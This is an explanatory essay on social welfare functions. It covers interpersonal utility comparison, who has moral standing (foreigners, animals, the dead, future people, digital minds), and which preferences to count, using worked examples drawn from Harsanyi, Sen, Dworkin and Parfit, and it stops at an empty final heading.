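# Whose preferences should count in a social welfare function, and whether utility can be compared between people

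## What a social welfare function is and what goes into it

A social welfare function is a rule that takes information about each person's utility and returns a ranking of outcomes for the group. Utility is a number that represents either how good an outcome is for a person or how high it ranks in that person's preferences. These two senses differ when people want things that do them no good. Economists use social welfare functions to study taxes, climate policy and health policy, where almost every choice helps some people and hurts others. Philosophers use them to state moral views precisely. Utilitarianism, for example, ranks outcomes by the total of everyone's well-being.

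Take a group of two, Ada and Ben, who face three options.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's utility | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben's utility | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Sum | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Ada likes A best and C least, and Ben has the opposite order. A rule that adds their utilities ranks A first. Four decisions come before the addition, and changing any of them can change which option ranks first.

Someone first has to decide who is in the group. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* begins with a "population of interest", the individuals whose well-being the decision-maker takes into account. Philosophers say that these individuals have standing. If Ada lives across a border and the decision-maker counts only residents, the table has one row and C ranks first.

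Anyone constructing a social welfare function must also decide which preferences to count. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, describe Ahmed, who wants to catch a seven o'clock train and prefers to leave home at six because he wrongly believes he must. He could leave at half past six, and he would rather spend the extra half hour at home. If Ben likes C because of a similar mistake, the 4 in his row may be the wrong number to use.

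The table also assumes that one point for Ben is worth the same as one point for Ada. Nothing so far supports that assumption, and most of the problems in this subject start with it.

The last component is the rule for combining the numbers. One option is to add them. Leximin ranks outcomes by how well the worst-off person does, and moves up to the next worst-off only to break ties. It ranks B first because the lower number in B is 3, while in A and C it is 0. A prioritarian rule also adds, but it first passes each number through a function that flattens out as the numbers rise, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. If that function is the square root, A scores about 3.2, B about 3.7 and C 2, so B again ranks first. Adler favours prioritarianism and treats the choice among these rules as an ethical one.

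### What makes a life go well

If utility measures how good an outcome is for a person, we need to say what makes an outcome good for them. Philosophers mostly sort the answers into three families.

Hedonists hold that well-being consists in pleasant experience and the absence of pain. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer. Objective-list theorists name goods that improve a life whether or not the person wants or enjoys them; Greaves and Lederman give understanding, accomplishment, deep relationships, freedom and beauty as likely entries. The theories can disagree about a woman who spends ten miserable years on a book, finishes it, and would do it again. A hedonist counts the years as a loss to her, while a preference theorist counts them as a gain because she prefers the life with the book. An objective-list theorist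 can count the accomplishment as good for her even if she later wishes she had never started.

Theorists who start from what people want usually end up working with preferences, which rank options, rather than with desires. One reason is that counting satisfied desires gives silly results, as Greaves and Lederman point out. If a person badly wants a good job and slightly wants a new bicycle, getting either one satisfies one desire, but the job does far more for her. A preference ranking can place the job without the bicycle above the bicycle without the job.

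A social welfare function can take its numbers from any of the three accounts, but Adler insists that the account must allow comparisons between people. To make these comparisons, a hedonist can appeal to similarities between two people's brains, and an objective-list theorist can appeal to similarities in their circumstances. But a preference theorist starts with separate rankings for Ada and Ben, with no obvious link between them.

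### Ordinal, cardinal and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility

Utility numbers can carry more or less information about a person. Ordinal utility records only the order in which a person ranks the options. If Ada's utilities of 10, 4 and 0 for A, B and C are ordinal, then 10, 9 and 0 would represent her preferences equally well, and so would 3, 2 and 1, since each set puts A above B and B above C.

Cardinal utility also records how the gaps between options compare. Ada's step from B to A is 6 points and her step from C to B is 4, so on a cardinal reading the upper step is one and a half times the lower. Multiplying all her numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, preserves that ratio. Replacing them with 10, 9 and 0 changes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* compares a harmless change of scale to switching from centimetres to inches,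 which changes the figures but not the lengths.

If all we can observe is what people prefer, the standard way to get cardinal utilities is to look at preferences over gambles, as the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proposed in 1944. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates the method with a person who likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. Bananas get a utility of 1 and coconuts a utility of 0. The person then chooses between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. They take the gamble when *s* is close to 1 and the strawberry when *s* is close to 0. The utility of the strawberry is the value of *s* at which they are indifferent. If that value is 0.5, strawberries lie midway between coconuts and bananas, and if it is 0.1,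 they lie close to coconuts.

The procedure works only if the person's preferences meet four conditions. The person can compare any two prospects. They never prefer one prospect to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Mixing the same chance of another prospect into both sides of a choice does not reverse their preference. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it decides every choice. The utility of any gamble then equals the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an apple has a utility of 0.3 and a strawberry 0.5, and a coin toss decides which one the person gets. The person values the apple as much as a 30 per cent chance of a banana, and the strawberry as much as a 50 per cent chance. Replacing each fruit with its equivalent gamble turns the coin toss into a 40 per cent chance of a banana,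 so its utility is 0.4.

The zero and the unit of such a scale are arbitrary, because the measurer chose to put the coconut at 0 and the banana at 1. Suppose the measurer had instead given 0 to lemons, which the person likes less than coconuts, and 1 to grapes, which the person likes more than bananas. The coconut might then be at 0.3 and the banana at 0.8. The strawberry would move from 0.5 to 0.55, still midway between them, and the person's ranking of gambles would not change. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but measure the same temperatures.

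If Ada's and Ben's numbers are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, Ada's 4 for option B means that she is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of C. Ben's 3 means that he is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of C and a 25 per cent chance of A. These indifferences are facts about Ada and Ben, but the maximums of their scales, 10 for Ada and 4 for Ben, are arbitrary.

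A gap twice as large on this scale may not mean twice as much good for the person. A cautious person's numbers reflect their caution as well as how much they like each outcome, and Greaves and Lederman note that theorists disagree about whether the scale matches how good outcomes are for the person.

### The Pareto principle

The Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, ranks some outcomes without comparing well-being between people. Adler states it in two parts. If each person is equally well off in two outcomes, the outcomes are equally good. If everyone is at least as well off in the first as in the second, and someone is better off, the first is better. The ex ante Pareto principle applies the same idea to prospects, whose outcomes are still uncertain. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

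If we add an option D to the table, with 3 for Ada and 2 for Ben, both of them do better under B, so B is better than D. Rescaling either person's numbers cannot change this judgement, because it depends only on how each person ranks the two options.

The Pareto principle is hard to reject, but it leaves many choices unranked. It cannot rank A, B and C, because Ada and Ben disagree about every pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes that most changes in public policy hurt some groups to benefit others, so the principle cannot rank them either.

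### Multiplying Ben's numbers by ten

We can change the unit of Ben's scale by multiplying his numbers by ten, so that A, B and C have utilities of 0, 30 and 40 for him. This changes none of his preferences. He still prefers C to B and B to A, and he is still indifferent between B and the gamble that gives him C three times in four. But the sums are now 10 for A, 34 for B and 40 for C, which reverses the old ranking.

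With a milder factor even B can win. Any multiplier between 2 and 4 puts it first; with 3, for example, the totals are 10, 13 and 12. Each of the three options therefore comes out on top under some choice of Ben's unit, and his preferences are equally consistent with all of those choices. (Moving his zero would not matter here. Adding 100 to each of his numbers adds 100 to every total and leaves the order alone.)

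The problem of interpersonal comparison arises here because adding utilities requires knowing how large Ben's gain is relative to Ada's. This is a unit comparison, and two people's separate preferences do not obviously provide one. Switching from sums to another rule does not remove the difficulty. In Adler's example with four people and three outcomes, rescaling each person's numbers separately moves one outcome from last place to first under the utilitarian sum, and also changes the prioritarian and leximin rankings. Adler argues that two sets of numbers containing the same information about well-being should yield the same ranking. If comparisons between people are meaningless, the original and rescaled numbers contain the same information, and the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice between them.

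Either there are facts about how one person's gains compare with another's, or somebody has to choose a common scale and defend it. Few people doubt such comparisons in easy cases. Greaves and Lederman imagine a man who gives five dollars towards a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region because he loses far less than the child can expect to gain. They take it as given that some such comparisons are true, and think no sane analysis of large-scale policy can do without them. It is harder to explain what makes these comparisons true, especially for someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfied preferences.

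### From Bentham's sum to Bergson's function

The earliest approach was to add up individual interests. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, wrote in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that the interest of a community is "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". He took a person's interest to lie in more pleasure and less pain, and the Cambridge economists Alfred Marshall and Arthur Pigou later added up people's satisfactions. In the 1930s many economists gave up comparing one person's satisfactions with another's, which left them with little besides the Pareto principle. Nicholas Kaldor tried to extend that principle in 1939 by counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this test can rank one situation both above and below another,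 and it does little for the losers if the compensation isn't paid. Bergson (1938), in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics*, had already taken a more general approach, which Paul Samuelson restated in 1947. It starts from a function that gives each allocation of goods a score, and leaves the function's form open. If allocations that everyone finds equally good always get the same score, the function can be written as W(U₁, …, Uₙ), where each U represents one person's preferences and W combines them, either by adding them as Bentham did or in some other way.

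Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, explain how this formula handles arbitrary units. Samuelson said that anyone who changes the utility scales should change W to match, so that every social decision stays the same. After multiplying Ben's numbers by ten, one would add a tenth of his utility to Ada's, and A would still win. The rescaling is harmless only because W now includes the judgement about how much Ben's gains matter next to Ada's. Bergson and Samuelson accepted that someone must make such judgements and that they are ethical. On Fleurbaey and Mongin's reading, the judgements need not compare utilities and could instead compare people's wealth or the bundles of goods they consume. Kenneth Arrow later used the name "social welfare function" for something else, a method for turning any set of individual rankings into a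 group ranking, and proved that no such method meets a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Whether that result applies to Bergson's function was disputed for decades. Fleurbaey and Mongin agree with Samuelson that it does not, but they call the function useless for policy decisions as it stood, because its inventors never said what form W should take beyond satisfying the Pareto principle.

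## Who counts: strangers, children, animals, the dead and future people

The formula W(U₁, …, Uₙ) takes the list of individuals from 1 to n as given, and formal work often doesn't discuss who belongs on it. Ng (1990), for instance, sets aside in a footnote whether the list includes animals. But the choice of whom to include can greatly affect the ranking, as when leaving Ada out moved C from last place to first.

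Giving someone standing does not settle how much weight their good gets. A government could give Ada standing but count her good at half the weight of a resident's. A and B would then tie on 5 points, and C would come last with 4.

### Four grounds for standing

People who defend a limit on who counts usually base it on community membership, being affected by the decision, having preferences, or being able to feel.

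| | Member of the community | Affected by the decision | Has preferences | Can feel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners | No | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Infants | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| People with severe dementia | Yes | Yes | Some, often not their earlier ones | Yes |
| Animals | Disputed | Yes | Few, mostly about the present | Many can; shrimp and insects are uncertain |
| The dead | Formerly | Disputed | Formerly | No |
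| People not yet born | Not yet | Yes, and some exist only because of it | Not yet | Not yet |

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, observe that governments give more welfare support to their own citizens than to foreigners who are poorer, would benefit more and deserve help at least as much. A special duty to citizens could explain this without implying that foreigners don't count, just as a father can feed his own child first while still thinking the neighbour's child matters. The stronger view that foreigners' losses count for nothing would permit a government to dump poison across the border for even the smallest gain at home.

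Counting everyone a decision affects avoids that result. The philosopher R. M. Hare takes this approach in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982). Hare's moral judge imagines being in each affected party's position, with that party's desires, and gives equal interests equal weight. But a hammer affects a rock, and nobody counts the rock, because nothing can go well or badly for it. Affected things count only if they have a good of their own, and we still need to know which things do.

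If well-being consists in satisfied preferences, the natural test for who counts seems to be whether a being has preferences. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) ascribes a preference to a mouse in pain, even though it cannot think "I wish this would stop", because the pain matters to the mouse. A thermostat set to 22.5 degrees also acts to bring about one state of the world rather than another. Tomasik gives the thermostat a tiny weight, and would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. Most people would prefer to say that a thermostat has no preferences. They then need to explain how it differs from the mouse, and the obvious difference is that the mouse can feel.

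A social welfare function that based utilities on present desires would include infants but give them too little weight, because they have so few desires. McMahan's *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing* examines the view that death is bad for people because it cuts off desires that give them a reason to go on living. An infant has hardly any such desires, and those it has are for things like being held now. While asleep it presumably has none, so on this view death would be bad for a waking infant but not for a sleeping one, which McMahan calls absurd. He thinks death is bad for an infant because it loses the goods its later life would have contained, whether or not it can want them yet.

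People with severe dementia may no longer remember or care about their earlier plans, but they can still be frightened, in pain, or soothed by a familiar voice. This ability to feel is enough for them to count. A preference theorist also has to decide whether their earlier plans still count, which becomes urgent when someone has left written instructions about treatment.

### The dead

The dead feel nothing, so the case for counting them rests on the preferences they had. Suppose a man's friends promise him on his deathbed to look after his children, then ignore the promise. Hare holds that they harm the man's interests. A clear-headed person can want above all that his children not starve after his death, and it is prudent for him to seek that outcome even though he will never learn whether it happens. In Hare's view, frustrating a person's desire is against their interest even if they are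 unaware of it or dead.

The reply, which goes back to the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is that the man's desire ended when he died, so it can't be frustrated, and that he no longer exists, so he can't be harmed. McMahan, writing about the badness of death itself, answers the point about desires. He accepts that losing the desire to scratch because an itch has gone away is as good as scratching. But if a blow to the head made a novelist stop caring about her half-written book, she would have lost something even though she had no frustrated desire. McMahan argues that if losing such a desire is bad for someone who survives the loss, it should also be bad for someone who doesn't.

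A defender of Hare can say that the victim of the broken promise is the man while he was alive, because his greatest wish was already going to fail as he lay trusting his friends. A hedonist will reject this, since breaking the promise changed nothing the man felt. A preference theorist may accept it, but then has to explain why the wishes of every past generation about religion, land and the conduct of their descendants don't count too. One can condemn the friends without settling this dispute, because the children suffer and the living lose the comfort of trusting such promises.

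### People not yet born

When the population is fixed, total and average utility rank outcomes the same way, because the average is always the total divided by the same number. For Ada and Ben, totals of 10, 7 and 4 become averages of 5, 3.5 and 2. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that choosing total well-being for a fixed population therefore does not settle how to rank outcomes when the number of people changes, as it may with decisions about climate policy or funding contraception.

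Suppose that option B could also include a third person, Cora, whose utility would be 1, and that a life with utility above zero is worth living.

| | Ada | Ben | Cora | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B without Cora | 4 | 3 | – | 7 | 3.5 |
| B with Cora | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2.67 |

Adding Cora raises the sum and lowers the mean. The ranking by sum now also depends on where zero is set, which made no difference when the group was fixed. If we lower everyone's number by 2, the ranking by mean stays the same, but the sum is 3 without Cora and 2 with her, so adding her now lowers the sum.

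The economist John Harsanyi, whose essay Sen and Williams print next to Hare's, preferred mean utility. He describes a moral judgement as the choice someone would make between two societies if they had an equal chance of being anyone in the one they chose. A chooser who maximises expected utility would rank societies by their mean utility, (U₁ + … + Uₙ)/n. Such a chooser would prefer an even chance of being Ada or Ben to a one-in-three risk of being Cora.

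Harsanyi's thought experiment favours the mean only because it assumes that the chooser will exist in either society. If the chooser instead has an equal chance of being any of the three possible people, and never existing scores 0, B is worth 7/3 without Cora and 8/3 with her, which restores the ranking by sums.

Friedman quotes the economist James Meade for the standard objection to judging a world by its mean well-being. In Meade's example, two prosperous communities have no economic effect on each other, but one has a somewhat lower standard of living. If that community ceased to exist, the mean would rise, so the world would count as better. A defender of the mean can count everyone who ever lives and measure well-being over whole lifetimes, as Greaves does. Killing the poorer community's members would then lower the mean, because it would shorten lives that are still counted. But a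 world in which that community had never existed can still have a higher mean, and so count as better.

Averaging can even rank adding a miserable person above adding happy ones, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion. If a hundred people each have a welfare of 10, adding ten more at 5 lowers the mean to about 9.5, while adding one person at −5, whose life is worse than no life at all, lowers it only to about 9.9.

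Hare preferred the sum, which has its own problem. A thousand people at 100 have a total of 100,000. A million people at 0.2, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 200,000, so the sum ranks their world higher. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. One way to avoid it is to subtract a fixed amount, say 2, for each person before adding. The million people then contribute a large negative number, but people with modestly good lives also lower the total. Adding eight people like Cora would count as worse than adding one person at −5, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again.

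Others deny that creating people is good or bad in itself. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson, who was "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If neutral means equally good, the view contradicts itself. Adding Cora at wellbeing level 1 and adding her at level 5 would each be as good as not adding her, so they would be equally good, though level 5 is better for her and worse for nobody. Greaves reports theorems about several short lists of intuitions like these, which prove that no ranking can satisfy every intuition on any one list. Every position on future people therefore has to reject some intuition that looked obvious.

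### Animals

Anyone who thinks a being counts because it can feel has to count many animals, and then needs to know how much they can gain or lose. Between 2021 and 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities tried to estimate the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species. A welfare range is the gap between the best and worst states an individual can be in, and the human range was set at 1. The researchers took a hedonist view of well-being and assumed that equal amounts of well-being count equally, whoever has them.

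There is no agreed way to measure how intense a chicken's pain is, so the researchers started from theories of what pleasure and pain do for an animal, such as helping it to learn or to choose. They listed about a hundred traits that might go with a greater capacity for pleasure and pain, and searched the literature for evidence of each trait in each species. They combined the results from several models and adjusted them for how fast an animal may experience time and for the probability that it feels anything at all. The median estimate was 0.515 for pigs, 0.332 for chickens and 0.031 for shrimp.

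The estimate for chickens is very uncertain, with a 5th percentile of 0.002 and a 95th of 0.869. In an illustration by Rethink Priorities, a caged hen is half as badly off as a chicken can be, and a cage-free hen a quarter as badly off. If good and bad states are equally far from zero, then on the median estimate, moving twelve hens out of cages for a year does as much good as a year of healthy human life. It takes two thousand hens on the low estimate and about five on the high one.

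Brobin (2026), in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, mainly criticises the project for counting traits as simply present or absent. Shrimp and bonobos both score as social, although bonobos probably have far more complex social lives. Some species may also score low only because few people have studied them. Bob Fischer, who led the project, accepted these limits and described the models as toy models whose precise numbers he had never taken very seriously. He added that the errors bias the results in different directions, and that the alternatives deserve low confidence too. That seems right, so the project is better evidence against confidently giving animals zero weight than for any particular exchange rate between hens and people.

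If some artificial minds could feel, or had preferences of the kind that count, both their number and the weight given to each would matter. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such minds could get far more well-being from a given resource than people do. Software is quick to copy and may need little energy to run. They imagine that the energy one human uses in a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. A single mind might also enjoy pleasures more intense than any human's, much like Robert Nozick's imaginary "utility monster". *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the argument fails to distinguish one mind outweighing a human from many minds doing so together. The distinction affects the choice between sum and mean, because extra copies with average well-being raise the sum but not the mean. Shulman and Bostrom say that, on a simple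 utilitarian view, humans would have to hand over everything. They suggest a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds and 0.01 per cent to humans. This would be nearly as good by the utilitarian standard. It would perhaps be over 90 per cent as good by an ordinary human standard, because such minds could make the world vastly richer.

### Concern in place of standing

A decision-maker who finds these questions unmanageable could give standing only to existing people who can state their preferences. Everyone else would count only to the extent that those people care about them. Parents want their children to do well, many people care about animals, and most would like their descendants to have a habitable planet. If the function counts those wishes, the decision-maker doesn't have to estimate a welfare range for shrimp or decide whether the dead have interests. The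 approach also appeals to people who think a public body should act on its members' values rather than on a philosopher's theory.

The problem is that protection then depends on who happens to care. An orphan whom nobody loves gets less protection than a child with a large family, though a burn hurts both equally. If people stop caring about hens, the hens' suffering no longer counts, even though it continues. The problem is worse when people are hostile. Hare discusses a Nazi who wants there to be no Jews around, and answers that the Jews' suffering outweighs any such desire a real Nazi has. He can say this only because the Jews count in their own right. If they didn't, only their sympathisers' wishes would weigh against the Nazi's.

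Counting people's concern for others creates a different problem when those others already count in their own right. If Cora's ten friends want her to do well, her good counts once for her and again for each friend, so popular people get more weight than lonely ones. Ng argues in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* that where even informed preferences differ from happiness because of pure concern for others, we should count happiness instead.

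Other people's concern is safer to use as evidence of someone's welfare. Infants, people with severe dementia and animals cannot answer a survey, and whoever looks after them often knows best how they are doing. A carer can help estimate their welfare without adding anything to the measure of her own.

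## Which of a person's preferences count

Once Ada has standing, we still need a number for her row. A preference theorist bases it on her preferences, but hardly anyone would count all of them. Ada may have her facts wrong, want something out of spite, or have stopped wanting what she cannot get. Philosophers have proposed filters that correct or remove such preferences before adding up the numbers. Much of the appeal of a preference theory is that nobody has to judge what is worth wanting, but some of the filters seem to require that judgement.

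### Mistaken preferences

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, distinguishes people's actual preferences, which show in what they choose and say, from their informed preferences, which they would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Suppose Ron has pneumonia, and medicine A would cure him while medicine B would do nothing, but he asks for B because he believes it is the better drug. His informed preference is for A, and Harsanyi thinks that ethics and welfare economics should define Ron's utility by that preference.

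This filter corrects only errors of fact. Harsanyi imagines Peter, a gifted young man who could become a mathematician or a historian and picks history. An observer may say that Peter chose wrongly if he misjudged his abilities or his chances of a job, but not on the grounds that mathematics is the more valuable subject, if Peter does not care about that kind of value.

As Harsanyi admits, an observer can correct Ron's preference only with the best information the observer has. When Ron works out his own informed preference, he uses his own beliefs and gets B again. So in practice the filter replaces a person's beliefs with the observer's. Few people mind when a doctor does this for pneumonia, but an official who is sure there is no afterlife could use the same filter to discard most of what a monk wants.

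The philosopher James Griffin raised a different difficulty. A man dislikes caviar now but would love it if he trained his palate. His informed preference seems to be for caviar, yet he would not enjoy eating it tonight. Harsanyi answers that Griffin has described the preference too loosely. The man's informed preference is for caviar eaten with a trained palate, and he has no liking for it without one. That seems right, but it means we have to ask what people's informed selves would want for them as they actually are, rather than what those informed selves would want for themselves.

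Richard Brandt proposed testing desires through "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly pictures, as vividly as possible, the consequences of satisfying a desire and of leaving it unsatisfied. He counts a desire as rational if it survives this process. Harsanyi objects that an addict's craving might survive any amount of it, and would then count as rational even if the addict had concluded that he would be much better off without the drug. Harsanyi would rely on the addict's considered judgement instead, and an addict whose craving persists can try medication or hypnosis. By the same standard, an addict who carefully weighs the facts and decides to continue has an informed preference for the drug.

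Some philosophers think we should count actual desires. Heathwood notes that many regard defective desires as a decisive objection to this view, but Ron's case is weak evidence for that objection. Ron wants B only because he wants to get well, so his actual preferences, taken together, already favour A. Informed preferences matter more when knowing the facts would change a person's basic aims, but it is then much harder to know what the person would want.

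Ng, by contrast, argues that even well-informed people give too little weight to their future welfare and have inborn drives that serve their biological fitness at the expense of their happiness. In Ng's view, if ignorance is a reason to discount a preference, so are these tendencies, and someone who keeps correcting for them will end up counting happiness instead of preferences. Harsanyi can reply that Ron would agree he had made a mistake if he learned the facts, but a mother who knows all the facts and still puts her children before her own happiness would not think she had made one.

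### Spurious preferences

Harsanyi also excludes preferences that are not really the person's own, which he calls spurious. For example, some people wash their hands dozens of times a day because of a compulsion they wish they didn't have. Others talk themselves into liking whatever is fashionable, and may end up unsure what they do like.

The filter works well for a hand-washer who wants to stop, because she herself rejects the compulsion. It is harder to justify when the person has no complaint. Harsanyi mentions John Rawls's example of a man who spends all his time counting blades of grass, and suggests that the more pointless behaviour looks, the more likely it is that a psychological disturbance explains it. But that is the observer's judgment of the behaviour. If the man says calmly that he enjoys counting grass and wants no help, the only evidence of compulsion is that his hobby is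 strange. Discarding his preference for that reason is close to the kind of judgment that Harsanyi would not let anyone make about Peter's choice of history.

### Antisocial preferences

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) discusses an example in which Sen compares two ways of making a poor man better off at a rich man's expense. In one, the government taxes the rich man and gives the poor man the money. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich man, which the poor man enjoys. Suppose each man's utility is the same in both cases. A rule that depends only on utilities must then rank the two outcomes as equally good. Sen calls such rules welfarist and takes the example to show that they leave out something important.

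In his essay in the collection by Sen and Williams, Harsanyi excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice from social utility. He argues that our duties to other people rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of malice. A sadist's hunger and headaches still count, because Harsanyi excludes only the hostile part of his personality.

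Hare thought the exclusion unnecessary because no real Nazi's desire could outweigh the suffering of his victims. Chang points out that the desire need not be intense. If we hold each Nazi's satisfaction and each victim's suffering fixed and keep adding Nazis, the sum eventually favours persecution. But whether persecution is wrong surely does not depend on how many people support it.

Sen and Williams doubt that Harsanyi can say which preferences to exclude without relying on a moral judgement. He presumably wants to keep the preferences of two applicants for the same job, although satisfying one frustrates the other. He also cannot exclude every preference that opposes someone else's preferences, because his own objection to envy is one of those. They add that removing the malice from a person's preferences may leave a set that is not consistent enough to yield a von Neumann–Morgenstern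 scale.

It is unclear whether Harsanyi is still a preference utilitarian. He can maintain that the sadist's own preferences determine what is good for the sadist, but he has to give up the claim that the ranking of outcomes depends only on how good they are for each person. Chang, who favours a similar filter, accepts that the resulting theory is neither utilitarian nor welfarist in Sen's sense.

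Vallentyne (1991), in *The Problem of Unauthorized Welfare*, looks for a position between counting suspect preferences in full and ignoring them. Robert must choose whether to play disco or opera for himself and Maria. He enjoys both equally, and she likes only disco. In the first case, Robert also gets 60 points of spiteful pleasure from making Maria sit through opera. In the second case, he has the same spite, but Maria has a meddlesome wish for him to listen to opera, and satisfying it would give her 70 points.

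| | Robert | Maria | Sum | Sum without the suspect preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Case 1, opera | 120 | 0 | 120 | 60 |
| Case 2, disco | 60 | 60 | 120 | 120 |
| Case 2, opera | 120 | 70 | 190 | 60 |

Counting every preference in the first case makes opera as good as disco, so Maria may have to endure opera because Robert is spiteful. Ignoring the suspect preferences in the second case selects disco, although both of them prefer opera. Vallentyne's solution starts with the options that would be permissible if suspect preferences did not count. Those preferences may then change the choice, but only if each person ends up at least as well off as under at least one of those options. This permits opera in the second case and forbids it in the first. The rule protects victims and still allows suspect preferences to be satisfied when this is harmless,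 but someone has to decide which preferences are suspect.

### External preferences and double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed excluding a much wider range of preferences. He would count personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, but not external preferences, which are about what other people should get or how they should live. In his example, a white applicant might support a law school's policy of excluding black applicants because it improves his own chances, or because he despises black people. Dworkin would count only the first of these preferences.

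Suppose that Ada and Ben apply for the last place at a law school, and that twenty townspeople who will never study law each have a slight preference, worth 0.1, for a student of Ben's race.

| | Ada gets the place | Ben gets the place |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 |
| Twenty townspeople together | 0 | 2 |
| Sum of personal preferences | 6 | 5 |
| Sum of all preferences | 6 | 7 |

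Ada wins if only personal preferences count, but loses if the townspeople's wishes count too. Dworkin calls this a form of double counting, because Ben's chances then depend on what others think of him as well as on what he and Ada stand to gain. H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving out the townspeople's wishes is undercounting, since it treats something they care about as worth nothing. Chang agrees that Dworkin's label begs the question, because only someone who has already decided that external preferences shouldn't count would see this as double counting.

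The double-counting charge fits some external preferences better than others. It would fit if the townspeople were Ben's friends and simply wanted him to do well, like Cora's friends in the previous section. But counting their contempt for Ada's race does not count anybody's good twice. A better reason to exclude it is that the townspeople want Ada to get less because of who she is, and acting on that preference would defeat the purpose of a procedure meant to give everyone equal consideration. Dworkin also makes this argument. Harsanyi at first excluded only the hostile preferences but later accepted that all external preferences should be excluded.

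Such a broad filter can also exclude too many preferences. Dworkin would ignore personal preferences that depend on external ones, such as an ascetic's wish to consume less so that others can have more. Chang observes that a planner who followed this rule would see some benefit in stopping environmentalists from recycling, because the satisfaction they get from it wouldn't count. Chang would count moral convictions that shape how people want to live and exclude only those about how others should live.

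### The book and its two readers

Sen's liberal paradox shows that external preferences cause problems even when utilities are not added together. Mr A disapproves of a certain book. He would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Ms B enjoy it. Ms B would like to read it, but would be even more pleased if Mr A had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
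| Mr A | Nobody reads it | Mr A reads it | Ms B reads it |
| Ms B | Mr A reads it | Ms B reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal will say that Mr A should decide between reading the book himself and nobody reading it. He would rather not read it, so nobody reading it ranks above Mr A reading it. By the same reasoning, Ms B should decide between reading it herself and nobody reading it. She would rather read it, so Ms B reading it ranks above nobody reading it, and therefore above Mr A reading it. But both of them would rather Mr A read it than Ms B, so the Pareto principle ranks Mr A reading it above Ms B reading it. The ranking is therefore circular, and every option ranks below another.

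Sen concludes that the Pareto principle cannot hold in every case. Sen and Williams suggest that Mr A's wish about his own reading may matter more than his wish about hers, even if he feels the second more strongly. Removing the external preferences altogether also breaks the circle. Mr A then cares only that he doesn't have to read the book and Ms B only that she gets to, so the best outcome is that she reads it. But both of them would actually prefer another outcome, which is the problem Vallentyne noticed with Robert and Maria. Chang would keep the Pareto principle and let people give up their rights, so that Mr A could agree to read the book in her place. But Mr A would then have promised to read a book he hates, and someone may have to make sure he does.

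### Remote preferences

Dworkin's filter is about fairness to others. Some preferences seem irrelevant for a different reason, because satisfying them does nothing for the person who has them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who seems to have a fatal disease. Parfit strongly hopes the stranger will recover, but later forgets the meeting. Years later the stranger is cured, and Parfit never hears of it. If every satisfied preference improved a person's life, the cure would have made Parfit's life better, which he finds implausible.

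Parfit and Griffin therefore suggest counting only preferences about conditions that significantly affect a person's own life. Harsanyi calls this sensible but perhaps unnecessary, since a sensible person gives very low priority to distant matters anyway. But some sensible people care more about distant matters than he assumes. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, asks whether one would rather save ten thousand acres of rain forest or get an important boost to one's career. Many people could prefer to save the forest without thinking that it would do more for their own well-being.

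Sobel argues that preference theorists face a problem whether they count all of a person's preferences or only some. If all of her preferences determine her well-being, then whatever she prefers on balance is best for her, and she can never knowingly sacrifice her own good. If only some do, we need a principle for picking them out, and Sobel finds none in the literature that works. We also need to explain why morality should attend to her well-being when she cares more about the forest. Sobel would let each informed person decide how to allocate the weight her concerns get in moral decisions. This respects the woman who chooses the forest, but it also lets the twenty townspeople use their weight against Ada, so we would still need to filter out hostile preferences.

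Hedonists often cite remote preferences as a reason to count happiness instead. *Confusing welfare and happiness* (2009) replies that hedonism also overrides what people want for themselves. Under hedonism, happiness is what is good for someone even if he cares more about truth, however carefully he has thought about it.

### Adaptive preferences

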